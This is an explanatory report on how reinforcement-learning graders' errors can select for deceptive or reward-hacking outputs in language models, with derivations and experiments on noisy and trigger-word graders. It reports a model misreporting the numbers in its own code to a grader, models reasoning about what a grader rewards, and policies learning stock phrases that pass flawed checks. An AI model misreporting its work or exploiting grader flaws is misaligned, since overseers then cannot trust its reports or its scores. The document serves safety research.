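# Which Grader Errors Make Reinforcement Learning Select for Deceptive Outputs

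## How a grader's verdicts change what a model says

Developers use reinforcement learning on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, after the models have learned to predict text. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it produces answers like the high-scoring ones more often. The grader is sometimes a person but usually a substitute: a reward model (a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer), a language model acting as judge, or an automatic check such as a unit test, a small program that runs submitted code and returns pass or fail.

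All of these graders make mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rate or Fate?* that unit tests check only some of the cases that code must handle, that human labels contain errors, and that models can exploit the weaknesses of model judges. Training treats a mistaken verdict the same way as a correct one. Some mistakes average out over thousands of verdicts and only slow training. Others repeatedly reward the same kind of misleading answer until the model gives it routinely. Telling the two apart takes a little algebra, starting from the training loop.

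### From prompt to update

Training begins with a prompt, such as a maths problem or a request to fix a bug. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and this distribution is called the policy. The algorithm samples an answer from the policy, and the grader gives it a numerical score, the reward. One prompt, one sampled answer and its reward make up an episode.

The reward is very often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the usual sources of these verdicts: matching the final answer against a known solution, running code, and checking format constraints. When there is no reference solution, developers can use a language model as the judge instead.

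A policy gradient method then turns rewards into a change in the model. It subtracts a baseline, typically some average reward, from each answer's reward to get the answer's advantage. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, note that the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing the optimum. The method shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. So in practice an answer's absolute score hardly matters. A reward of 0.6 makes an answer more likely if competing answers score 0.4 and less likely if they score 0.8.

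The baseline can come from the other answers to the same prompt, as in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the workhorse of reasoning training. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

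If a grader accepts two answers in a group of eight and rejects six, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected answer has an advantage of about −0.58. If one accepted answer is correct and the other is wrong but convincing, both have the same advantage, so the update strengthens them equally.

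Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the weight of a pass depend on how rare passes are. If the grader accepts six of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of +0.58. If it accepts only one, that answer gets +2.65. Mroueh shows more generally that the algorithm reinforces successes more strongly than it penalizes failures when success is rare, and does the reverse when success is common. So on a hard prompt where seven honest attempts fail and one bluff passes, the bluff gets the largest positive weight possible in a pass/fail group of eight.

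If a grader accepts all eight answers to a prompt, its rewards don't reinforce a bluff among them. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when every answer in a group succeeds, or none does, all the advantages are zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The rewards reinforce a bluff only if another answer to the same prompt scores lower.

### Mistakes, tricks and deceptive answers

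A grader makes a false positive error when it rewards a bad answer, and a false negative error when it fails to reward a good one. Neither term specifies why the grader was wrong, so a false positive need not involve deception.

In this report, a deceptive output is an answer that scores higher because it gives the grader a false belief about the answer's truth or quality, whether or not the model intended to deceive. When the grader is a model, "belief" is shorthand for the interpretation of the answer that led to its verdict.

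One way to apply the definition is to replace the false part of the answer with the truth and check whether the score drops. Suppose a coding model writes "I ran the full test suite and everything passed" when it ran no tests. If the model had admitted this, a grader who relied on the false claim would have given a lower score. The answer is deceptive under the definition because the false claim raised its score.

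An honest mistake, by contrast, does not contribute to the grade. A model that drops a minus sign halfway through a calculation may still pass because the grader skipped that line, but it would have scored just as well with the correct sign.

An empty trick contains no claim for anyone to believe. For example, a judge model might tend to output "correct" whenever a reply opens with a certain stock phrase, even if nothing follows. A policy that learns to emit the phrase exploits a fault in the grader but misinforms nobody. The growth equation derived below depends only on rewards, so it covers both empty tricks and lies. An experiment in which a model learns an empty trick can therefore support the equation without showing whether that model would ever have produced a convincing lie.

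The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case from November 2026 that comes close to the definition of deception. When peralice ran Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat, an automatic grader flagged some solutions. On a quick read, the flags looked like bugs in the grader because the model's account of its code sounded honest. But the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model reported, which changed what the solution did. The work took a couple of days on a benchmark and involved no training, and peralice calls it very tentative. If a quick human read had set the reward in a training run, the model would have been rewarded for the misreport.

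### When the deceptive share grows

We can sort the policy's answers to a single prompt into two kinds, deceptive and honest. Let x be the probability of a deceptive answer, and let R_D and R_H be the mean rewards of deceptive and honest answers. Language models use the softmax function to turn internal scores into probabilities. With two options, it reduces to x = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score of the deceptive option minus the score of the honest one.

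A policy gradient step moves z according to what the algorithm happens to sample. With probability x it draws a deceptive answer, and the reward pushes z up with a strength of 1 − x. With probability 1 − x it draws an honest answer, and the reward pushes z down with a strength of x. On average:

change in z ∝ x(1 − x)R_D − (1 − x)x R_H = x(1 − x)(R_D − R_H)

Subtracting a baseline from both rewards leaves the difference unchanged. What remains is to convert movement in z into movement in x. A small step in z changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, which brings in the same factor a second time. With η for the learning rate,

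dx/dt = η x²(1 − x)² (R_D − R_H)

Rad and colleagues derive this equation for bad and good answers under GRPO, where the reward gap is also divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except the gap is positive when x is between 0 and 1, so the deceptive share grows when deceptive answers earn more on average than honest ones and shrinks when they earn less. The grader's overall accuracy does not appear in the equation.

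The squared factor makes rare habits very slow to spread. It equals 0.0625 at x = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at x = 0.01, more than 600 times smaller. This is partly because the model seldom samples a rare kind of answer, so that kind of answer gets few updates. The softmax is also flat near its ends, so even a sizeable change in score barely moves the probability. If the gap is constant, integrating the equation shows that a habit takes about 13 units of time to rise from 10% to 50%, where one unit is 1/(η × gap). Rising from 1% to 50% takes about 108 units.

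This equation is closely related to the replicator equation from biology, in which a type grows in proportion to its share and to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the population average. For two types, the replicator equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(R_D − R_H), with no square. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores only resembles the replicator equation, while natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by how much the probabilities change, matches it exactly. Under the unsquared form, the climb from 1% to 50% takes about 4.6 units instead of 108. The choice of form therefore greatly affects how long a rare deception stays rare, but not whether it grows or shrinks. Large networks probably follow neither form closely, because they share parameters across prompts and a habit reinforced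 on one prompt can carry over to another.

If x is exactly 0, it stays at 0 under either equation. Rad and colleagues describe this as a barrier, because training reweights answers that the policy already produces and cannot amplify one that it never samples. Even a habit with a 1% share appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* concludes that many current models probably finish training without some of the exploits that their rewards favour, because they never sampled them. A training run without exploits is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound, since another policy might sample an answer that exploits a flaw in it.

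### Where training stops under a KL penalty

If the growth equation runs forever, x goes to 0 or 1. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the trained policy's answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

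The end point follows from a balance. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from an honest answer to a deceptive one brings no net benefit. The move gains R_D − R_H in reward. It costs β times the amount by which deception's log-odds already exceed their starting value. Equating the two gives

final odds of deception = starting odds × exp((R_D − R_H)/β)

Here the odds are x/(1 − x), and every answer of a given kind has the same expected reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof of the general formula, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

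Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers are deceptive, deceptive answers earn 0.2 more reward than honest ones, and β = 0.1. The starting odds of deception are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying them by exp(0.2/0.1), about 7.39, gives final odds of 0.82, which is a deceptive share of about 45%. Doubling β to 0.2 lowers that share to 23%, and halving it to 0.05 raises it to 86%. If honest answers instead earn 0.2 more than deceptive ones, with β at 0.1, the deceptive share falls to about 1.5%.

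*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence for updating it. On that reading, a grader who overrates deceptive answers by 0.2 supplies false evidence of about 7 to 1 in their favor. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) stresses that linear differences in reward produce exponential differences in probability, so that at a β of 0.001 the optimal policy keeps effectively one solution. It also notes that answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds at any β, so a deceptive answer does not become more likely relative to an honest one with the same reward.

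The 45% is an idealization, and real training departs from it in known ways. Shah and colleagues found that only one of four common ways of implementing the KL penalty gives an unbiased gradient. The version that GRPO popularized is biased, so it does not optimize the intended objective. Group normalization also changes the end point. Mroueh shows that with pass/fail rewards, it divides the exponent by the standard deviation of the rewards. When about half of all answers pass, the standard deviation is close to 0.5, which doubles the effect of the gap and would raise the 45% to roughly 86%. The formula predicts the direction of change, and how steeply the outcome depends on the gap, better than it predicts the exact share at which a given run will settle.

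### Which answers an error favours

Real answers do not fall into two uniform kinds, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of the selection rule that does not assume they do. The paper uses this version to study models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but the rule applies to any behaviour measurable on a bounded scale.

Let g be such a measure, for instance 1 if an answer cites an invented source and 0 if it does not, and let r be an answer's reward. Their Theorem 1 compares the KL-penalized end point with the starting policy. Written with β as the strength of the pull back (Shapira and colleagues use its inverse), it reads:

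change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

The covariance and the expectation are both taken over the starting policy's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that the behaviour tends to occur in those answers with a high exponential of reward.

Theorem 2 covers weak optimization, where β is large. The exponential is then nearly linear in reward, so reward can replace it. If g covaries positively with r on average across prompts, weak enough optimization makes the behaviour more common. For a yes-or-no behaviour on one prompt, this condition means that answers with the behaviour receive more reward on average than answers without it, which is also the condition in the growth equation. The size of the shift contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting share, so a model that almost never shows the behaviour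 barely changes.

The average can be misleading under strong optimization because the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the shift.

An example with two graders shows how much this matters. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are honest and 10% are deceptive, with β = 0.1. Both graders accept each honest answer half the time and accept 20% of deceptive answers overall. The careless grader accepts each deceptive answer with a 20% chance. The gullible grader accepts every deceptive answer that cites an invented source, which is a fifth of them, and rejects the rest. On a batch of the starting policy's answers, the two graders would make the same number of mistakes of each type.

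Under the careless grader, every deceptive answer has an expected reward of 0.2, compared with 0.5 for honest answers, and the deceptive share falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Under the gullible grader, answers with invented sources get a reward of 1, and their share of all answers rises from 2% to about 77%. This increase would be hard to notice early in training, because deceptive answers as a group still get a lower average reward than honest ones, so their total share would fall at first.

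Graders that make the same number of errors can affect a policy differently, because the effect also depends on whether the errors keep falling on answers that the policy can learn to repeat. Rad and colleagues show that when errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad, the outcome depends on a single number, J, the rate at which the grader accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. When errors depend on some other feature of the answer, the outcome depends on how much reward that feature earns and how often the policy already produces it.

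Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in training runs that make a trait more or less common. These measurements give researchers a shared way to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

### Selection without a motive

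These derivations don't refer to what a model knows or wants. In the standard set-up, the reward is not an input to the network, and the algorithm uses it to update the parameters after the answer is complete. The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares the process to breeding dogs that happen to sit on command, rather than teaching a dog with biscuits. In the case of deception, people reward some answers that they would not have rewarded if they had known more, and training makes answers of that sort more likely. The model does not need to represent the reward or intend to mislead anyone. *Physics of RL* gives the limiting case of a model that memorizes a good action for every training environment and earns high reward without any concept of reward.

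The same rewarded behaviour can also have different internal causes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a model that pursues reward for its own sake, one that pursues it as a means to a later goal, and one that follows a collection of narrow habits. All three can score equally well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that they may behave in radically different ways after deployment. The growth equation can predict that a false claim of having run the tests will spread, but it can't identify which of these models is making the claim.

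Still, models do sometimes consider the grader. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning in some scenarios about what an evaluation was for and which behaviour it would reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions during such training. Correct outputs alone do not show why a model produced them, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for measuring this tendency.

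Reasoning of this kind doesn't change the selection rule, but it could raise the starting frequency of deception. Rare deceptions spread slowly because the policy seldom samples them. A model that works out what its grader will believe could produce the rewarded falsehood far more often than chance, and so start well above the range where x² keeps growth slow.

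## Random grading mistakes

A model can learn which bad answers its grader will accept only if the grader's mistakes follow a pattern, and some mistakes don't. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a grading error random when its probability depends on nothing about the prompt or answer except whether the answer is good or bad. A tired examiner who ticks the wrong box on one script in ten makes errors that are close to random. If an examiner lets answers through because they are long, the errors depend on length and so aren't random.

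### From two error rates to J

J is a − b, where a is the share of good answers the grader accepts and b is the share of bad answers it accepts. An error-free grader has J = 1. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, a and b are also the average rewards of good and bad answers, so J is the reward gap in the growth equation.

With x now standing for the share of bad answers, the equation becomes

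dx/dt = −η J x²(1 − x)²

Random false positives raise the average reward of every bad answer by the same amount, and random false negatives lower the average reward of every good answer by the same amount. The gap between good and bad answers shrinks, but good answers still earn more on average as long as J is positive. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for a full language model. If the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, random errors multiply the expected gradient by J. If it also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the gradient is also multiplied by the standard deviation of the error-free rewards divided by that of the noisy rewards.

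The sign of J gives three regimes:

- **Learning (J above 0).** Good answers earn more on average, and bad answers die out.
- **Drift (J = 0).** The average update is zero. Single updates are not, because a group of eight answers is a small sample, so the policy wanders. Rad and colleagues compare this wandering to genetic drift.
- **Reversal (J below 0).** Bad answers earn more on average and take over.

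J differs from accuracy. If 90% of a policy's answers to a hard prompt are bad, a grader that rejects every answer is right 90% of the time but has a J of 0.

A grader that accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones has J = 0.5. If half of the policy's answers are bad, the grader passes 40 good answers and 15 bad ones out of every 100, so more than a quarter of all passes go to bad answers. The share of bad answers still falls, because a good answer earns an average reward of 0.8 and a bad one 0.3. In the time units of the growth equation, the share takes about 27 units to drop from 50% to 10%, compared with 13 under an error-free grader. By then only 3 answers in 100 are bad ones that pass, although the grader has not improved.

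Rad and colleagues also say that training with J = 0.5 under GRPO takes "roughly twice" as long. That holds early on but is too optimistic later. Integrating the GRPO version of the equation for this grader shows that the fall from 50% to 10% takes about 2.3 times as long as with an error-free grader, and the fall from 10% to 1% takes more than five times as long. This is because GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the penalty on a failure only when failures are rare, and a grader that keeps rejecting a fifth of the good answers keeps failures common.

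### Training runs at different values of J

Rad and colleagues tested the three regimes on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on 10,239 problems, using groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They used unit tests to get the true verdict on each program, then flipped verdicts at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. The score is the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt, according to the unflipped verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

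| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. The change in the last row is stronger than the theory predicts, since a grader with a J of −0.1 should affect the model only a tenth as strongly as an error-free grader. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have written longer answers as it got worse, and the training software gave zero reward to any answer that exceeded the length limit. Those zeros would have lowered the effective J further.

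The noisy runs might eventually have reached 20.8%. The theory predicts that they would, because the noise should slow learning without changing the final accuracy. But all runs stopped after two passes through the data, while accuracy was still climbing, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where it would have settled.

In the two rows at J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The difference is 1.4 points, or about eight problems out of 594, so it is only suggestive. Rad and colleagues connect it to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas imply the opposite, that errors die out faster when the grader never rejects a good answer. The arithmetic of early training fits the result better. On a prompt that the model solves 12.8% of the time, a grader that rejects most good answers and all bad ones passes very few answers, and group normalization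 gives each rare pass a large weight. In a group of eight, the average push towards good answers is about a quarter stronger than under the grader that accepts 70% of bad answers.

### Flipping the rewards of 40% of questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most striking tolerance of random grading mistakes in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems with PPO, an older policy gradient method in which a second network predicts the baseline. For a random share of questions, they inverted the reward of every answer, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. With 40% of questions inverted, which makes J equal to 0.2, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without any inversion. At 50%, where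 J is 0, training failed.

This result partly reflects the model rather than the noise. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded stock phrases of careful reasoning such as "First, I need to". The same model reached 70.21% accuracy, which then declined because the model kept re-examining finished solutions until it reached its output limit. They conclude that Qwen had already learned to reason during pretraining and that reinforcement learning mostly brought out that ability. If so, most of the climb from 5% depended very little on the grader, and the last few points are a better measure of how much the wrong verdicts lowered accuracy.

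Random grading mistakes do more harm in the other model families and set-ups. Lv and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that did much worse than Qwen even with error-free rewards. When rewards were inverted on 30% of questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. The result probably differs because the theory follows the average update, while a real run takes a limited number of noisy ones. When a weak model gets every attempt at a question wrong, the rewards don't separate good answers from bad ones, and inverting them rewards a batch of wrong answers. The resulting updates cancel on average, but they can damage the model before that happens.

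### Errors on single answers and on whole groups

Lv and colleagues inverted the results for whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to do little harm beyond slowing convergence. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of error directly and found that errors on single answers did more harm. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, with three unit tests each, and scored it by the share of tests passed on 90 others. The best score was 0.900 with error-free rewards, 0.891 when they inverted the results for whole groups of answers 10% of the time, and 0.864 when they inverted the results for single answers at the same rate. For a second model, GLM4 9B, the corresponding scores were 0.905, 0.900 and 0.866. Most of the comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the sizes of the differences are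 uncertain.

Plesner and colleagues explain why whole-group errors are mild. Inverting every reward in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the correct one, so at p = 0.1 training keeps 80% of its signal.

Errors on single answers also give a J of 0.8, but group normalization weakens the signal further. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a policy that is right 90% of the time keeps only about 62% of the signal. Such errors can also cause updates when there should be none. If all eight answers to a prompt are correct, their rewards are equal and produce no update, even if the grader inverts all eight verdicts. With independent errors on 10% of answers, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight gets the wrong verdict. If exactly one does, the algorithm penalizes that correct answer with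 the largest weight possible in a group of eight.

For whole-group errors, Plesner and colleagues found that average scores late in training stayed within one point of the error-free run at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. Their confidence intervals include larger losses, of nearly three points at the 20% rate. At rates of 40% and above, scores dropped substantially.

### When a delay becomes a loss

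The slower learning caused by random grading mistakes is harmless only if training can run longer and nothing else limits how far the policy can change. In practice, developers stop after a fixed number of steps, and many limit that change with a KL penalty.

With the penalty, a weaker signal lowers the policy's final accuracy, because the end-point formula now multiplies the starting odds of a bad answer by exp(−J/β). Suppose half the starting policy's answers are bad and β = 0.1. Training with an error-free grader (J = 1) leaves about 0.005% of answers bad. At J = 0.5 the share is 0.7%. At J = 0.1 it is 27%, and more training will not reduce it. For GRPO with a fixed penalty, El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors always leave the policy less accurate than error-free grading would, but still more accurate than it was at the start.

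In their experiments, the drop in scores caused by grading errors varied greatly between models. They flipped the verdicts on individual answers and trained with a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. With a grader that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of correct ones, Qwen3-4B scored 24.87% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 52.24% with error-free rewards. At the same error rates, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points. Llama-3.2-1B had the largest drop, 30.7 points, on grade-school maths at J = 0.1.

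J can't be the whole explanation, because at the same J one model lost 27 points and another lost almost nothing. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point to the training set-up as another factor. These runs combined a fixed number of passes through the data with a KL penalty, and they left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can move the policy. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the accuracy of the noisy run rose by about 6 points. So some of the damage probably came from large updates in the wrong direction that a more typical training run would have limited.

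### The dispute over coin-flip rewards

One well-known result seems to contradict the theory. If a coin flip decides every reward, J is 0 and the policy should drift. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse.

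There are three competing explanations. The paper that reported the effect attributes it to clipping, which limits each update in proportion to an output's current probability. Likely outputs can therefore gain more probability in absolute terms than unlikely ones, so the policy drifts towards what it already favours, which for Qwen was a useful habit of reasoning in code.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to leaked test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In this explanation, random rewards made the model more likely to retrieve memorized answers. They brought no meaningful improvement on newly generated ten-step calculations.

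Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. They derive bounds showing that the clipping effect is too small to act as a learning signal, though it does make the policy more deterministic. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, where contamination is a less obvious explanation.

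The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the dispute is unresolved. In other experiments, therefore, a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the grader is informative. The dispute also shows a limit of J, which describes the effect of the rewards but not the algorithm's other effects on a policy with strong tendencies.

### Why random errors do not favour deception

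Random errors reward wrong answers, but they give no extra reward for being convincing. The grader that accepts 30% of bad answers passes a wrong answer with an invented citation as often as one that contradicts itself, so training does not favor one over the other. An answer that passes this way is not a deceptive output in the sense defined earlier, because removing its false claims while leaving it wrong would not lower its score.

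Under a KL penalty, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If a policy starts with 50% good answers, 30% plainly wrong ones and 20% wrong but persuasive ones, training under this grader with β = 0.1 shrinks the two wrong kinds to about 0.40% and 0.27%, which is still a ratio of three to two. A lucky guess can still outscore an admission of ignorance if the grader always marks such admissions wrong, but polishing the guess gives it no advantage.

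Without a KL penalty, the ratio does change, but not because of persuasiveness. Rad and colleagues derive how the mix of different kinds of bad answer changes during training. When J is positive, bad answers become rarer overall and their shares of the bad total become more equal, so the most common kind declines fastest. When J is negative, the most common kind of bad answer displaces the rest. That kind could be a persuasive falsehood or a plain blunder, depending on which bad answer the policy already produced most often.

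The experiments agree with the theory, but their evidence covers only ordinary mistakes. All of them counted correct answers in maths or code, and none measured lies or empty tricks. Random errors give persuasive answers no advantage by definition, but experiments can test whether a given grader's errors are random in this sense.

### Checking whether errors are random

An average error rate isn't enough to answer this, as the careless and gullible graders showed, and the average itself can change during training. For example, a grader might accept 80% of good answers regardless of tone, 50% of bad answers written confidently, and 10% of bad answers written hesitantly. If the starting policy writes equal numbers of confident and hesitant bad answers, the grader accepts 30% of bad answers overall, so J is 0.5, as in the earlier example. With β = 0.1, training raises the confident share of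 the remaining bad answers from half to 98%. The grader then accepts 49% of bad answers, and J falls to about 0.3, even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

Egashira and colleagues note that random errors have constant rates throughout training, while errors tied to some feature can become more or less frequent as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them. To test whether errors are random, a developer can compare error rates between long and short answers, or between confident and hesitant ones, separately for good and bad answers, and then repeat the measurement on the policy's own outputs later in training. If the rates change, something other than correctness affects the verdict. Constant rates don't prove that the errors are random, because the policy may not have found the relevant feature yet.

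Error rates measured on a fixed sample can wrongly predict which of two graders will train a better model. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these rates for two reward models on grade-school maths, using bad answers made by altering numbers in correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of the bad answers and rejected 39.2% of the good ones, for a J of about 0.59. The other, built on Llama 3.1, accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%, for a J of 0.46. Despite AceMath's higher J and far fewer false positives, Llama-3.2-1B reached only 52.52% when trained on AceMath's uncorrected verdicts, against 63.98% with the other reward model. Qwen3-0.6B showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Either the reward models' errors depended on more than whether an answer was correct, or the trained models' own mistakes differed from the altered answers in the sample.

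Plesner and colleagues saw another warning sign when they replaced unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, it later fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Random errors with a constant positive J can't produce that pattern on a fixed set of problems, because the grader's average score rises only when true accuracy does. But the researchers do not claim to have identified an exploit, since they had only one run per judge, and the judge scored training problems while the unit tests scored held-out ones. Their artificial errors could not have produced an exploit, because they redrew the errors each time a problem came up, which left the policy no consistent error to learn.

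## Errors tied to features of the answer

Training can change a grader's error rate when the errors depend on something the policy controls. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and any answer that contains a certain word. If 10% of the starting policy's wrong answers contain the word, J is 0.9. Once the policy writes the word in every answer, J drops to 0.

The end-point formula gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose 20% of the starting policy's answers are correct, which leaves 8% wrong with the word and 72% wrong without it. Correct answers and wrong answers with the word both earn a reward of 1, so they stay in a ratio of 20 to 8, while the other wrong answers almost disappear. With β = 0.1, about 71% of the final policy's answers are correct, whereas an error-free grader would have brought that share close to 100%. The formula also implies that the share of correct answers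 can't fall below the initial 20%, because they always get the top reward. In some real training runs, however, the share has fallen far below its starting value.

### Flaws planted in an arithmetic grader

Egashira and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check the answer exactly. They trained for 500 steps on fresh questions using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with groups of four answers. They set the difficulty so that about 20% of answers were right at the start and about 90% after training with an oracle. In the other runs, they planted a flaw in the grader but still used the oracle to measure true accuracy.

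Some of the grader's flaws were random. Others made it reject correct answers with a certain feature, such as the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed equation. The rest made it accept wrong answers if the number was close enough or the text contained a chosen word. The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 new questions (pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct).

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
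|---|---|---|
| None (oracle) | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use the equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

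Egashira and colleagues call the mildest outcome a delay, in which accuracy lags behind the oracle run but reaches a similar level. They classify the random errors and the rejected format as delays, though random rejections still reduced OLMo's accuracy by 13.5 points within the 500 steps.

Learning plateaued under the tolerant grader and the "Certainly" grader. By about step 50, the tolerant grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so rewards were equal in almost every group and learning stalled. The policy could still do the sums, but training had stopped favouring its correct attempts. With 16 attempts per question, the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" grader solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% for the oracle-trained model.

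Rewarding "python" caused performance to collapse, with only 4.0% of the questions solved in 16 attempts. "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because the policy answered differently after each word. After "Certainly", it wrote ordinary working and mostly got it right. After "python", it wrote Python-like code followed by made-up program output, and took its final answer from that output. In one example, the correct sum is 79.637 and the policy answers −33.054. The end-point formula does not account for this because it treats the probability of each answer as separately adjustable. In a neural network, rewarding some answers that contain code also makes other answers with code more likely, and these replaced answers that did the addition carefully.

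The same outcomes appeared across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the plateaus may not be fully stable. With one of the other algorithms, a run with the tolerant grader stayed level until about step 200 and then began to decline slightly.

### Conditional advantage

To explain which flaws cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a triggering feature t. They sample answers, compute each answer's advantage from the oracle's rewards, and average over the answers that have the feature:

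C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of sampled answers with the feature, and A* is the advantage under the oracle. For a single prompt, the conditional advantage C(t) is the accuracy of answers with the feature minus the overall accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of all answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.4. A feature whose answers are correct 40% of the time then has a conditional advantage of +0.5, and one whose answers are correct 10% of the time has −0.25.

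*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that GRPO with pass/fail rewards compares how often a feature appears in successful answers with how often it appears in failed ones. A positive conditional advantage therefore means that even an oracle grader would have reinforced the feature.

Egashira and colleagues tested the idea with about 60 further runs on OLMo. In each run the grader accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase, chosen from those that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

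| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

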